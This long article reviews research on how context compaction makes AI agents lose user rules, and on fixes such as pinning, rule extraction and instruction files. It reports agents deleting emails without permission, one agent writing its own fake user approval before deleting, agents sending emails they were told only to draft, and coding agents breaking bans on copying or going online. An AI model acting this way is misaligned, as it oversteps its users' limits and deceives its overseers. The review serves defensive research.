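Compaction can also help an agent follow its rules. Anthropic describes "context rot", the tendency of models to recall information less accurately as the context grows. Compaction makes the context much shorter, so the agent should more accurately recall any rules kept in the summary, although it loses the rules left out.

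### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues reran the inbox incident with a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, so the agent could not read them all before the harness compacted the history. The delete tool had no approval step, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard. The agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction, but made them afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. When the user restated the rule in sessions that started from the same summaries and mailboxes, this fell to 13 of 100.

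The comparison before and after compaction is limited because no session continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction. Some of the 30 sessions might have gone wrong anyway as they got longer. Restating the rule was a cleaner test because nothing else differed, and it cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half.

Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, even though the harness used the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints. Each summary was used in five sessions, so 25 sessions still had the rule. In one session where the rule was restated, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

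### How much survives in CONPACT

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, CONPACT, to measure how common the problem is, since one instruction in one mailbox is too little evidence. They wrote 15 constraints of five types, covering the agent's actions (such as drafting emails but never sending them), the information it may reveal, the process it follows, its preferences between equally good options, and the form of its output. They inserted each constraint into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens in each of three settings (tool use, web research and ordinary chat), which made 750 cases per setting for each compaction method. By default, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message.

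After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with all of them. The table shows the retention rates.

| Compaction method | Tool use (%) | Research (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (token-level compression) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
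| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The study's headline figure, that compaction retains 17% of constraints on average, is the unweighted mean of these 24 numbers and doesn't describe any particular system well. The first two methods lower the mean, and neither had much chance of retaining the constraints. One keeps only the last five turns, which can't include a constraint from the first message. Wang and colleagues limited the other, LLMLingua-2, to 500 tokens of output, when its default settings would have produced more than 10,000. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, averaged about 50% even though its histories were more than twice as long, but it ran on fewer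 cases, 300 per setting.

To measure compliance as well, Wang and colleagues gave a model a request that tested the constraint, with one permitted and one forbidden response to choose from. They combined the results into a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (C_compacted − C_without) / (C_restored − C_without)

Each C is a compliance rate. C_compacted is the rate after compaction, and C_without is the rate with the full history and no constraint, which captures what the model would have done anyway. For C_restored, the researchers added the constraint after the summary, just before the test request. For gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt in the tool-use setting, the rates were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

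(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 23.8%

So compaction preserved about a quarter of the effect the constraint could have had. Differences of a few points mean little, because shortening the history can itself change the model's choices. For example, LLMLingua-2 scored 7.5% even though it retained no constraints in this setting.

The same test gives some support to the idea that compaction relieves dilution. With the full tool-use history and the constraint in its first message, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65.1% of the time, so most of the gap between that and 98.3% existed before any compaction. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied more often after compaction (59.8%) than with the whole history and the constraint in view (45.7%). Both models complied almost every time when the constraint was restored to a compacted context, although its position just before the request must explain some of this.

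The problem also appeared without the multiple-choice format. In a version with six of the constraints, gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools, and it complied in 31.8% of cases after compaction. Without any constraint, it would have complied 27.8% of the time, so compaction had removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. In one case, the user had asked the agent only to draft emails, and it called the tool that sends them.

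### Length, position, wording and type

Compaction drops more constraints when the history is longer. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens, but no open model exceeded 36.3% at 100,000. Summaries hardly grow with the length of the text they replace. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for the shorter histories and 631 for histories ten times as long, so it had to fit the rules and far more other material into about the same space.

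Retention also depended on the constraint's position. With the same model and prompt, it was 36% for a constraint in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction to summarise comes directly after the history, so the latest constraints are closest to it. If so, a shorter history should help early constraints most, and it did. At 50,000 tokens, retention rose to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle but was almost unchanged at 81% for the last.

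Compacting earlier may not preserve more rules, because an agent that compacts at 50,000 tokens has to do it about twice as often as one that compacts at 100,000. If the second compaction were as likely to drop a rule as the first, a rule from the opening message would survive both with a probability of 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%, which is no better than one compaction at 100,000 tokens. The second might be less likely to drop the rule, since the rule would by then be part of a short summary, but CONPACT tested only single compactions.

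Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive compaction by changing how they state it. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, putting "This is an important constraint:" before the rule raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3%. Stating that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised it to 36.3%, and doing both raised it to 37.1%. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with little further gain after about 30. A harness that deletes each reminder after one step to save space loses the benefit of repetition.

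Process rules, such as always searching the web before answering, survived least often on average. In summaries written by models, preferences survived most often, but even their highest average was 36%. In several settings, rules about actions, such as not sending or changing things without permission, survived no more often than process rules.

A better summary prompt also recovers only part of the loss. Wang and colleagues modified the Anthropic prompt to explicitly require preserving every continuing user constraint. On the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with the 90.3% they reached by extracting constraints separately.

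Inserted constraints may be easier to lose than real ones because they have little to do with the surrounding work. So Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that programmers post about software projects, along with records of agents resolving those issues. One constraint told the agent to ignore certain error messages. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping the last five turns retained 17.5%, much more than it had with inserted constraints, because some agents had restated the constraint as they worked.

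Compliance with these natural constraints still ranged from 80% to 86% after compaction. Even with LLMLingua-2, which kept fewer than 1% of the constraints, the model chose the permitted response 80.2% of the time. Many of the constraints probably described what a competent programmer would have done anyway, or had left traces in the agent's earlier work. The researchers could not separate these explanations because every history came from an agent that had seen the constraints from the start.

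### Long tasks with stronger models

CONPACT mostly tested small open models on histories that other agents had produced. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents run for hours and compact their own histories. It used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The tasks came from PaperBench (reproducing machine-learning papers), ProgramBench (rebuilding existing programs without the source code) and PostTrainBench (training a small language model). Gemini rarely filled enough context to trigger compaction, so its results add little evidence about compaction.

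Varying the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model tested, did worse on PaperBench when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Each combination of task and setting had only two runs, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support any conclusion.

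They also compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold:

- *Self-summarisation*, OpenCode's default, has the agent's own model write the summary.
- *Tool-output pruning* also clears old tool results.
- *Filesystem offloading* saves the complete history to a file and tells the agent where to find it.
- *Discarding reasoning* removes older written reasoning before the model summarises.
- *Small-model summarisation* leaves the summary to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

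No compaction strategy clearly beat the default. Discarding reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, as did having Haiku write the summary. Neither change measurably lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score, so developers can't assume that a compaction method that works for one model will work for another.

The result for filesystem offloading is the most surprising of these, because offloading in principle loses nothing. It left the PaperBench scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about the same and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. The comparison measured task scores, not whether agents recover lost rules from the file. That seems doubtful, because an agent whose summary omits a rule has no cue to look for it.

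Salle and colleagues explain the stable scores by the design of the benchmarks. The goal never changes, and the agent's work is on disk, where it can read it again after compaction. The rules for how to do the work often exist only in the context. On ProgramBench, the opening message forbids the agent to copy the original program or to use the internet, and requires an original implementation. OpenCode's summary prompt explicitly asks for constraints that should persist, yet on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. The models differed greatly:

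| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Losses accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a dropped rule. But some of the increase from 0.92 to 1.93 probably occurs because the later summaries come mostly from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the two models that dropped the most rules to begin with. At the lowest threshold, they compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run, respectively, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.6.

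### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then ran another pass to check whether the next summary preserved them. In that check, 81% survived, compared with 75.5% under a stricter second judge.

The loss rate depended on the type of constraint. Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They dropped rules that restrain the agent about six times as often, losing 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch this file".

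The 81% average is much higher than CONPACT's 17%, but the two studies measured quite different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints were feature requirements, most of which CONPACT would have treated as part of the task. Excluding them lowers survival only to about 74%, so this difference explains little of the gap.

The model that writes the summary probably explains more of the variation in how many rules survive. On ProgramBench, with the same prompt and the same three rules, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. That gap is wider than the difference between the two studies. Models also differed in CONPACT, where GPT-5.4-mini retained far more than the open models.

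Wang and colleagues also built their histories differently. To reach 100,000 tokens, they joined an average of 128 separate conversations for each chat history and about seven agent runs for each tool-use history. A rule in the first message therefore had little connection with most of what followed, and a summariser could easily mistake it for part of a finished task. In a real coding session, the user's constraints usually concern the project that fills the rest of the context. Joining conversations and runs can't fully explain the low retention, because retention was also low in the research histories, most of which were single unbroken runs.

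The use of natural constraints doesn't fully explain the gap either, because CONPACT's best method retained only 28.6% of the constraints taken from GitHub. CONPACT also used a stricter judge, which required the summary to state the constraint, whereas Salle and colleagues' judge also accepted a clear implication. An operator can expect retention above 17% from a strong model in a coherent session, but below 81% for a "don't touch" rule or a run with many compactions.

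### Missing rules and actual violations

Salle and colleagues warn against concluding that agents cheated on ProgramBench because compaction had erased the rules, stating that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. Their detailed breakdown supports that mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs, compared with one of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of the GPT models' first violations followed a summary that had dropped the relevant rule, but those models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing would look much the same even if losing the rules had no effect.

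The researchers then excluded runs with a violation before the first compaction and checked for violations after each later one. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations broke the ban on internet access. In the Claude Code sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones, a difference that could also be chance.

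Runs with more compactions scored lower once Salle and colleagues gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero. But those runs were also longer, which gave the agent more opportunities to break a rule. An agent that is already copying the original program may also leave the ban on copying out of its summary, so the rule-breaking may cause the omission rather than result from it.

The controlled experiments found a much stronger link between losing a rule and breaking it. In the inbox sessions, agents violated the rule several times as often when the summary had dropped it, and *Governance Decay* reports violations in 38% of cases where a policy disappeared and none where it survived. In those tests, the forbidden action was an obvious next step. On ProgramBench the agent could usually keep programming without going online, and half of the dropped constraints in the coding sessions never became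 relevant again. Dropping a rule seems to do the most harm when the task itself leads towards the forbidden action, as tidying an inbox leads towards deleting mail.

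## Keeping constraints outside the summary

In pinning, the harness stores constraints apart from the conversation history and restores them word for word after every compaction, so the agent still sees a rule that the summary omits. Pinning is the most direct countermeasure to deletion, and it works very well in controlled tests. But it only works if the harness identifies the rule, the rule is still current, and the agent obeys it.

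Periodic re-injection also restates rules, but at intervals or events that a developer chooses, and mainly to counter dilution. Pinning restores each rule once after every compaction, with its wording unchanged. Asking the summariser to keep the rules is less reliable, because the model can fail to identify a rule or can reword it. Wang and colleagues found that even with an explicit request to keep constraints, summaries of chat histories kept fewer than 40% of them.

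### The procedure

1. *Extract*: when a message arrives from a trusted source, such as the user or the operator, the harness looks for instructions that should outlast the current step.
2. *Store*: it saves their exact words where neither the agent nor the summariser can edit them.
3. *Compact*: when the context reaches the threshold, it replaces the history with a summary as usual.
4. *Restore*: it adds the stored rules, word for word, to the shortened context.
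5. *Check*: before it calls the model again, it confirms that every rule is present in full. If one is missing, it repairs the context or stops.

Extracting the rules usually requires a model, but ordinary code can do the rest. Pinning reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that hostile text will interfere with a summary or imitate an operator's authority. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore proposes extracting the rules before the agent reads any outside text. It adds a second check, in which a model compares the new summary with each stored rule and code blocks or repairs any summary that fails. This check might have caught the error in the inbox session, where the summary turned "suggest deletions" into "delete".

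### Testing pinning with ConstraintRot

The main evidence for pinning comes from *Governance Decay*, by Shiyang Chen, and its benchmark ConstraintRot. Each session introduces a policy in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then gives the agent a series of harmless tasks. The final request, such as sending a contract draft to an external lawyer, can't be fulfilled in the obvious way without breaking the policy. The agent responds with a single tool call. Code checks that call for the forbidden effect, so no model has to judge whether a violation occurred.

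Five of the nine tasks use organisational rules: no external email, English only, a fixed channel for status reports, one approved cloud region, and no purchase above $100. The other four use safety norms that many models follow without being told to, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times with seven models in seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. The table gives violation rates for the four conditions that did not involve hostile text, with 27 sessions per model in each.

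| Violations (%) | No policy | Policy in view | After compaction | Compaction with pinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the policy more often after compaction than when they had never been given the policy at all. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like ordinary unfinished work. With 27 sessions per cell, however, these differences could also be due to chance.

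To test whether the missing policy was responsible, Chen used a model to check 405 compacted contexts from five of the models, including those with hostile text. The policy had survived in 90 of them, and the agent never broke it in those cases. In the other 315, where the policy was lost, the agent broke it 38% of the time. A keyword search across all seven models gave similar results, with violation rates of 1% where the policy survived and 43% where it was lost.

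That comparison could mislead if the models that write careful summaries are also careful agents, so Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of sessions when it worked from a summary without the policy, and in none when Chen put the policy back into the same summary. It also never broke the policy in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so context length alone didn't cause the failures, at least at that modest length.

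Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using only the five organisational rules and 15 sessions per combination:

| Violations (%) | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek summarises | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM summarises | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude summarises | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Violations depend on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summariser. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek violated the rules almost three times as often as Claude did. GLM's good record seems to come from its own summaries, since it broke the rules in about half of the sessions when another model summarised. Changing the summariser can therefore make a reliable agent unreliable. Pinning largely removes this dependence on the summariser.

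Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisational rules and by only 6 for the safety norms. Models mostly refuse to reveal a social security number whether or not a rule forbids it, so losing the rule changes little. The rules most at risk are those a model follows only because they were stated. A developer who tests compaction only with safety norms could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

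How much compaction raises violations also depends on where the rule enters the context. In tests of three models with the organisational rules, the increase was 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. There was no increase when the policy was in a system message that the harness preserved. An operator who knows the rules in advance can therefore get most of the benefit of pinning by writing them into the system prompt, provided the harness never compacts it. Pinning extends the same protection to rules that arrive later.

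Pinning had very few drawbacks in these tests. The restored policy took up about 47 tokens. Chen also checked whether pinning made agents too cautious by giving three models permitted versions of the forbidden requests, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit. With pinning, they completed 99% of 84 requests, compared with 90% when the policy was simply in the conversation. Chen thinks the explicit rule helps agents tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. Having the rule closer to the request may also help.

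### What zero violations in 27 sessions can show

A result of 0 out of 27 rules out a high violation rate but not a moderate one. For independent sessions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/27) ≈ 12.8%

Twelve of the 27 sessions use safety norms that the models mostly follow anyway. For the other 15, which use organisational rules, the upper limit is about 22%.

A single result of zero violations can be weak evidence. GLM-5.1 had none in 27 sessions after plain compaction without pinning, but had one in 15 when Chen tested it again on the organisational rules alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from one violation in 27 sessions to none with pinning, but an agent whose violation rate had not changed would score zero in more than a third of such tests. DeepSeek went from 16 violations to none, a drop too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

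Pooling results across models gives a tighter estimate of the violation rate. With pinning, there were 0 violations in 189 sessions across all seven models, and 0 in 270 in a larger run with five of them. For the larger run, Chen gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the violation rate. But a pooled rate could hide one weaker model, and each session contains only one forbidden request. At 1.4% per request, an agent that faced 100 such requests per run would break a rule at least once in 76% of runs. Pinning clearly prevents most of the violations that compaction causes in this benchmark, but the data can't show that it is reliable enough for an action that must never happen.

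ConstraintRot also makes extraction easy, because each session contains one clearly worded policy.

### Extracting the rules automatically

Wang and colleagues built a rule extractor and tested it on their CONPACT benchmark. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the assistant's previous message and the rules found so far. It decides whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it clearly would, the model adds a one-sentence version of the rule to a registry, which the harness appends to the context after compaction. If that is unclear, the model stores nothing.

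| Average over compaction methods (%) | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the registry | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.3 |
| Compliance after ordinary compaction | 54.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Compliance with the registry added | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| Compliance with the original constraint added | 98.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

The extractor recovered nearly all the compliance that a perfect copy of the constraint would have given. It is fast because it ignores tool results and the agent's own work. A research history of 100,000 tokens with a single user message took 0.03 seconds to process. The slowest case was a chat history, which took 12.93 seconds. Chat histories averaged 257 user messages.

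It was worst at catching rules about actions, such as drafting emails but never sending them, which are often the most damaging rules to break. It caught 88% of these on average and 83% in chat, where about one in six never reached the registry.

Unlike strict pinning, the registry stores a rewording of the constraint, which could lose a condition such as "unless I'm on holiday". The extractor also copies a short piece of the user's message as evidence, and a harness could restore the whole message or sentence instead. Wang and colleagues' retention measure doesn't penalize storing a one-off request as a permanent rule, though that mistake would make an agent refuse things it should do. Their 15 constraints were complete, self-contained sentences, which real users don't always write.

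### When the rules don't fit

Even perfectly extracted rules can be left out if the harness reserves too little space for them. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this in 48 cases with tight space. In 25 of them, ordinary pinning left out at least one applicable rule and called the model anyway, without warning. A similar method, which replays the exact text of the active policies, still did this in 20 cases when given some extra space. Checking that the complete set of rules fit before calling the model eliminated these silent omissions, because the harness stopped in those 25 cases instead.

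A policy is active if it could apply to the actions available at that moment. When the harness had to restore every stored policy, it stopped in all 48 cases, although the active policies alone would have fit in 23 of them. A long rulebook therefore reduces the agent's autonomy unless the harness can select the relevant policies.

Santos-Grueiro also designed a more elaborate scheme, ControlCapsule, which turns each policy into a structured record of who may do what, to which object and under what condition, along with the policy's source and an identifier. It never continued with missing rules either, but its records take up more space, so it stopped in 27 cases in its compact form and 31 in its verbose form. Santos-Grueiro concludes that it has no measured advantage over replaying the active policies exactly and checking them before the model acts. The extra structure might still help with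 audits or with rules about particular customers, but a developer has good reason to build the simple version first. The 48 cases were artificial, so they can't be used to estimate how often rules overflow in practice.

In a separate experiment, Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe actions in 90 sessions with five models, even though the policy was missing or damaged in 20 of them. This result isn't directly comparable with Chen's 38%, because the final request was neutral, while Chen's agents were directly asked for something forbidden. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every session. Finding no unsafe actions in 20 sessions is also compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents disclosed a protected document in 4 of 24 sessions without the policy and in none of 24 with it.

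### Shortening the context without rewriting it

A harness can also avoid the problem by keeping the messages that contain rules and removing other content. Observation masking clears tool results older than a set number of turns and keeps the system prompt, the user's request, and the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This saves a lot of space in programming tasks. In preliminary tests reported in *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

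One study compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using five configurations of 2025 models. Masking kept only the ten most recent tool results. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest configuration, the agent solved 54.8% of problems at $0.61 each with masking, 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries, and 53.4% at $1.29 with neither. Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five configurations. Its solve rate was about the same as with summaries in every configuration except Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. There it was five percentage points higher, but both methods did worse than leaving the history alone. Part of the saving came from shorter runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 44 turns with masking and 52 with summaries.

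These experiments measured solved problems and cost, not constraint violations. But as Salle and colleagues point out, the original task prompt stayed in the context throughout, so compaction could not delete any rules in it.

Masking only slows the growth of the context, so a long enough run still needs a summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues combined the two by masking from the start and summarising only after many more turns. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. A harness that did this would compact less often and so have fewer chances to lose a rule, but it would still need to pin its rules whenever it compacted. The masking window also needs tuning for each harness. The window size that worked best in one coding agent, SWE-agent, did badly in another, OpenHands, until the researchers increased it.

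Head-retaining compaction keeps the first and most recent turns and removes the middle. Chen compared four compaction methods and found violation rates of 38% when the harness kept only recent turns, 36% with hierarchical summaries, 26% with ordinary summaries and 0% when it kept the oldest turn along with recent ones. In the rerun of the inbox incident, the rule was in the opening message, so keeping that message would have preserved it.

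Santos-Grueiro got much worse results from a similar method. When recorded agent histories took up half the available space, keeping the head and tail preserved an early rule in 43% of cases. When they took up three times the available space, it preserved the rule in none. This is probably because keeping the first turns protects a rule only if it falls within them. A rule that the user adds halfway through a run is lost.

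Shah and Kathrotia infer from the success of masking that agents lose constraints when the context is rewritten, not when it is shortened. Chen's comparison contradicts this, because keeping only the recent turns did worst even though it rewrites nothing. Whether a constraint survives depends on whether the harness exempts the message containing it from removal or rewriting.

### Where the argument for pinning breaks down

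Pinning restores a rule after each compaction. This prevents the violations that deleting the rule would have caused, provided that the harness can extract the rule, the rule is still current, and the agent obeys it when it is visible. ConstraintRot meets these conditions almost by design, but real conversations often don't.

Extraction fails when nobody has stated the rule explicitly. A user who twice rejects a draft for sounding too formal has set a constraint, but there is no sentence to pin, and Chen excludes such cases. Some explicit rules are also hard to classify. Wang and colleagues instruct their extractor to ignore anything that applies only to the current task, which keeps the registry short. But "don't act until I tell you to" and "don't touch this file" could both look like part of one task. In the inbox experiment they restated the rule directly, so the experiment doesn't show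 whether the extractor would have caught it. A harness could avoid some of this guesswork by letting users mark a message as a standing rule.

A rule may also have changed since the harness stored it. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds rules to the registry but never removes them. One CONPACT constraint tells the agent to make changes without asking for confirmation, and another tells it to wait for approval before each change. A user might easily start with the first and switch to the second, and the registry would then restore both after every compaction. Models already struggle with withdrawn rules. *StateWise* (2026) cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model kept following constraints that the user had revoked. The failure rate rose from 0.01 to 0.40 as the number of constraints grew. To handle revisions, a harness has to record who set each rule and when, and retire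 it when the same person withdraws it. Recognising a withdrawal takes judgement, so a model can make mistakes here too.

When a user grants an approval under a conditional rule, the harness should store the approval, with its exact scope, next to the rule. Suppose a user says "don't delete anything until I confirm", later confirms a list of 40 emails, and compaction then removes the confirmation. If the harness pinned only the rule, the agent will see the ban but not the approval, so it will refuse to delete the emails or ask again.

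An agent may disobey a rule even when the rule is current and visible, as happened in some of the inbox sessions after the user had restated the rule. Pinning also protects only the rule, so the summary can still misdescribe the task and conflict with the rule. It would make sense to pin the user's original request as well, so that the agent can see what the rule was meant to limit.

Compliance can also fail when many rules apply at once. Chen pinned the relevant policy among 15 unrelated ones and found no violations in 60 sessions, but only one rule applied to each request. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) made many rules apply to the same answer, varying their number from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), once there were 80 rules, practically every answer from each of the five models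 broke at least one, however the rules were presented. Compliance with each rule can still be high in that case, since an agent that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would produce a flawless answer less than 2% of the time. But 95% is not good enough for a rule that forbids deleting customer data, so the harness should restore the few rules that bear on the next action and keep the rest in storage.

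Finally, a pinned rule can be diluted as soon as the agent resumes work, and up to 100,000 tokens may accumulate before the next compaction restores it. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, accuracy on even a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns. Pinning therefore works well with reminders, because the harness can repeat the exact stored text just before a risky step, whether or not a compaction has just taken place.

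## Instruction files and external memory

Pinning keeps a rule in the context for the length of one run. A rule that should also apply in later sessions, which start with an empty context, needs persistent storage, such as a file or a database. Compaction doesn't change the stored text, but the text influences the agent only while a copy is in the context, so storing a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

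### Three places to keep a rule

An *instruction file* is a document that people write for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads, or AGENTS.md, which many other coding agents read. It usually sits in the main folder of a software project, or repository, and explains how to test the project and what rules to follow when changing it. The harness loads it at the start of a session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file.

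A *progress file* holds notes that the agent writes for itself, such as a to-do list or a log of what it has tried. The notes enter the context only when the agent opens the file or the harness loads it automatically.

A *memory store* is a collection of short entries about users, facts and past tasks, built up over many sessions. A model writes the entries by condensing conversations, a step called consolidation. In later sessions, the harness searches the store and copies entries that seem relevant into the context.

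Suppose an online shop is having its billing code audited, and a user wants a coding agent to obey the rule "do not touch the billing module". The table shows what happens to that rule after a compaction and then a restart.

| Storage | Who records the rule | After compaction | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The user types it in | Stays in the context if the harness protects or reloads the file | The harness loads it again |
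| Progress file | The agent, if it thinks the rule worth noting | Stays on disk, but the agent may have to reopen the file | The agent has to know that the file exists and open it |
| Memory store | A model, if it picks the rule out of the conversation | Stays in the store, but a search has to find it | A search has to find it |

After the restart, the user asks the agent to fix a rounding error on invoices and doesn't mention billing. With the instruction file, the agent sees the ban before it starts. The progress file might contain "next: correct invoice totals" and nothing about the ban, which would lead the agent to edit the forbidden code. A search of the memory store for "invoice rounding" might not find an entry about the billing module. The instruction file seems most effective here, but it will still contain the ban a month later, when the audit is over.

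A rule from an instruction file survives compaction if it is in a system message that the harness preserves. If the agent opened the file itself, compaction can remove the rule along with other tool results.

### Four conditions for a stored rule to work

The case for storing rules in files is that the text stays the same however long the conversation gets. For that to prevent a violation, four things have to be true:

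1. The stored text states the rule correctly.
2. The rule is in the context when the agent is about to do something it covers.
3. The agent obeys the rule when it sees it.
4. Nobody has tampered with the rule, and it still applies.

If each of these were true 90% of the time, independently of the others, the stored rule would work 66% of the time (0.9^4).

### Recording the rule

A rule that a person types into an instruction file keeps its exact wording. The other two kinds of storage keep a rule only if a model records it. An agent writing progress notes chooses what to include much as it would when writing a summary, so it may also leave out instructions such as "don't touch this file".

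In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what models write into memory stores. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as where the user lives, but the user states it in only one of them. In the other, it comes from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models each turned these histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, five of which were adapted from existing memory systems.

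On average, the memories included only 61.5% of the claims that users made themselves, ranging from 36.5% for GPT-5.4 mini to 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers marked the passage that had to be kept, retention reached 98.2%. This supports letting users mark a message as a standing rule.

The study mainly examines a subtler error, which Zhan and colleagues call *authority collapse*. The memory keeps a claim but loses the record of who made it, so in a later session the agent can mistake a rumour for the user's own statement. Shah and Kathrotia cite the headline result, that this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and instructions. That figure counts every combination in which it happened at least once in 350 cases. On average, it happened to 17.8% of the claims that had not come from the user, and the highest rate was 44.3%. The average is this low mainly because the models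 left out 74% of these claims. About two-thirds of those they stored lost their source. The one combination without authority collapse had stored none of the claims.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a stored claim and a task that depended on it. Acting on the claim was right if the user had made it and unauthorised otherwise. The table shows averages for seven models.

| What the agent saw | Unauthorised actions (%) | Tasks completed when the user had made the claim (%) |
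|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim with its source described | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim alone, plus a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with its source described, plus the label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

Agents that saw only the claim acted on it about equally often whether or not the user had made it. Describing the source in words helped a little. A separate label classifying the claim by who had made it helped far more, but GPT-5.4 mini still acted without authority in 13.4% of cases when given both the description and the label.

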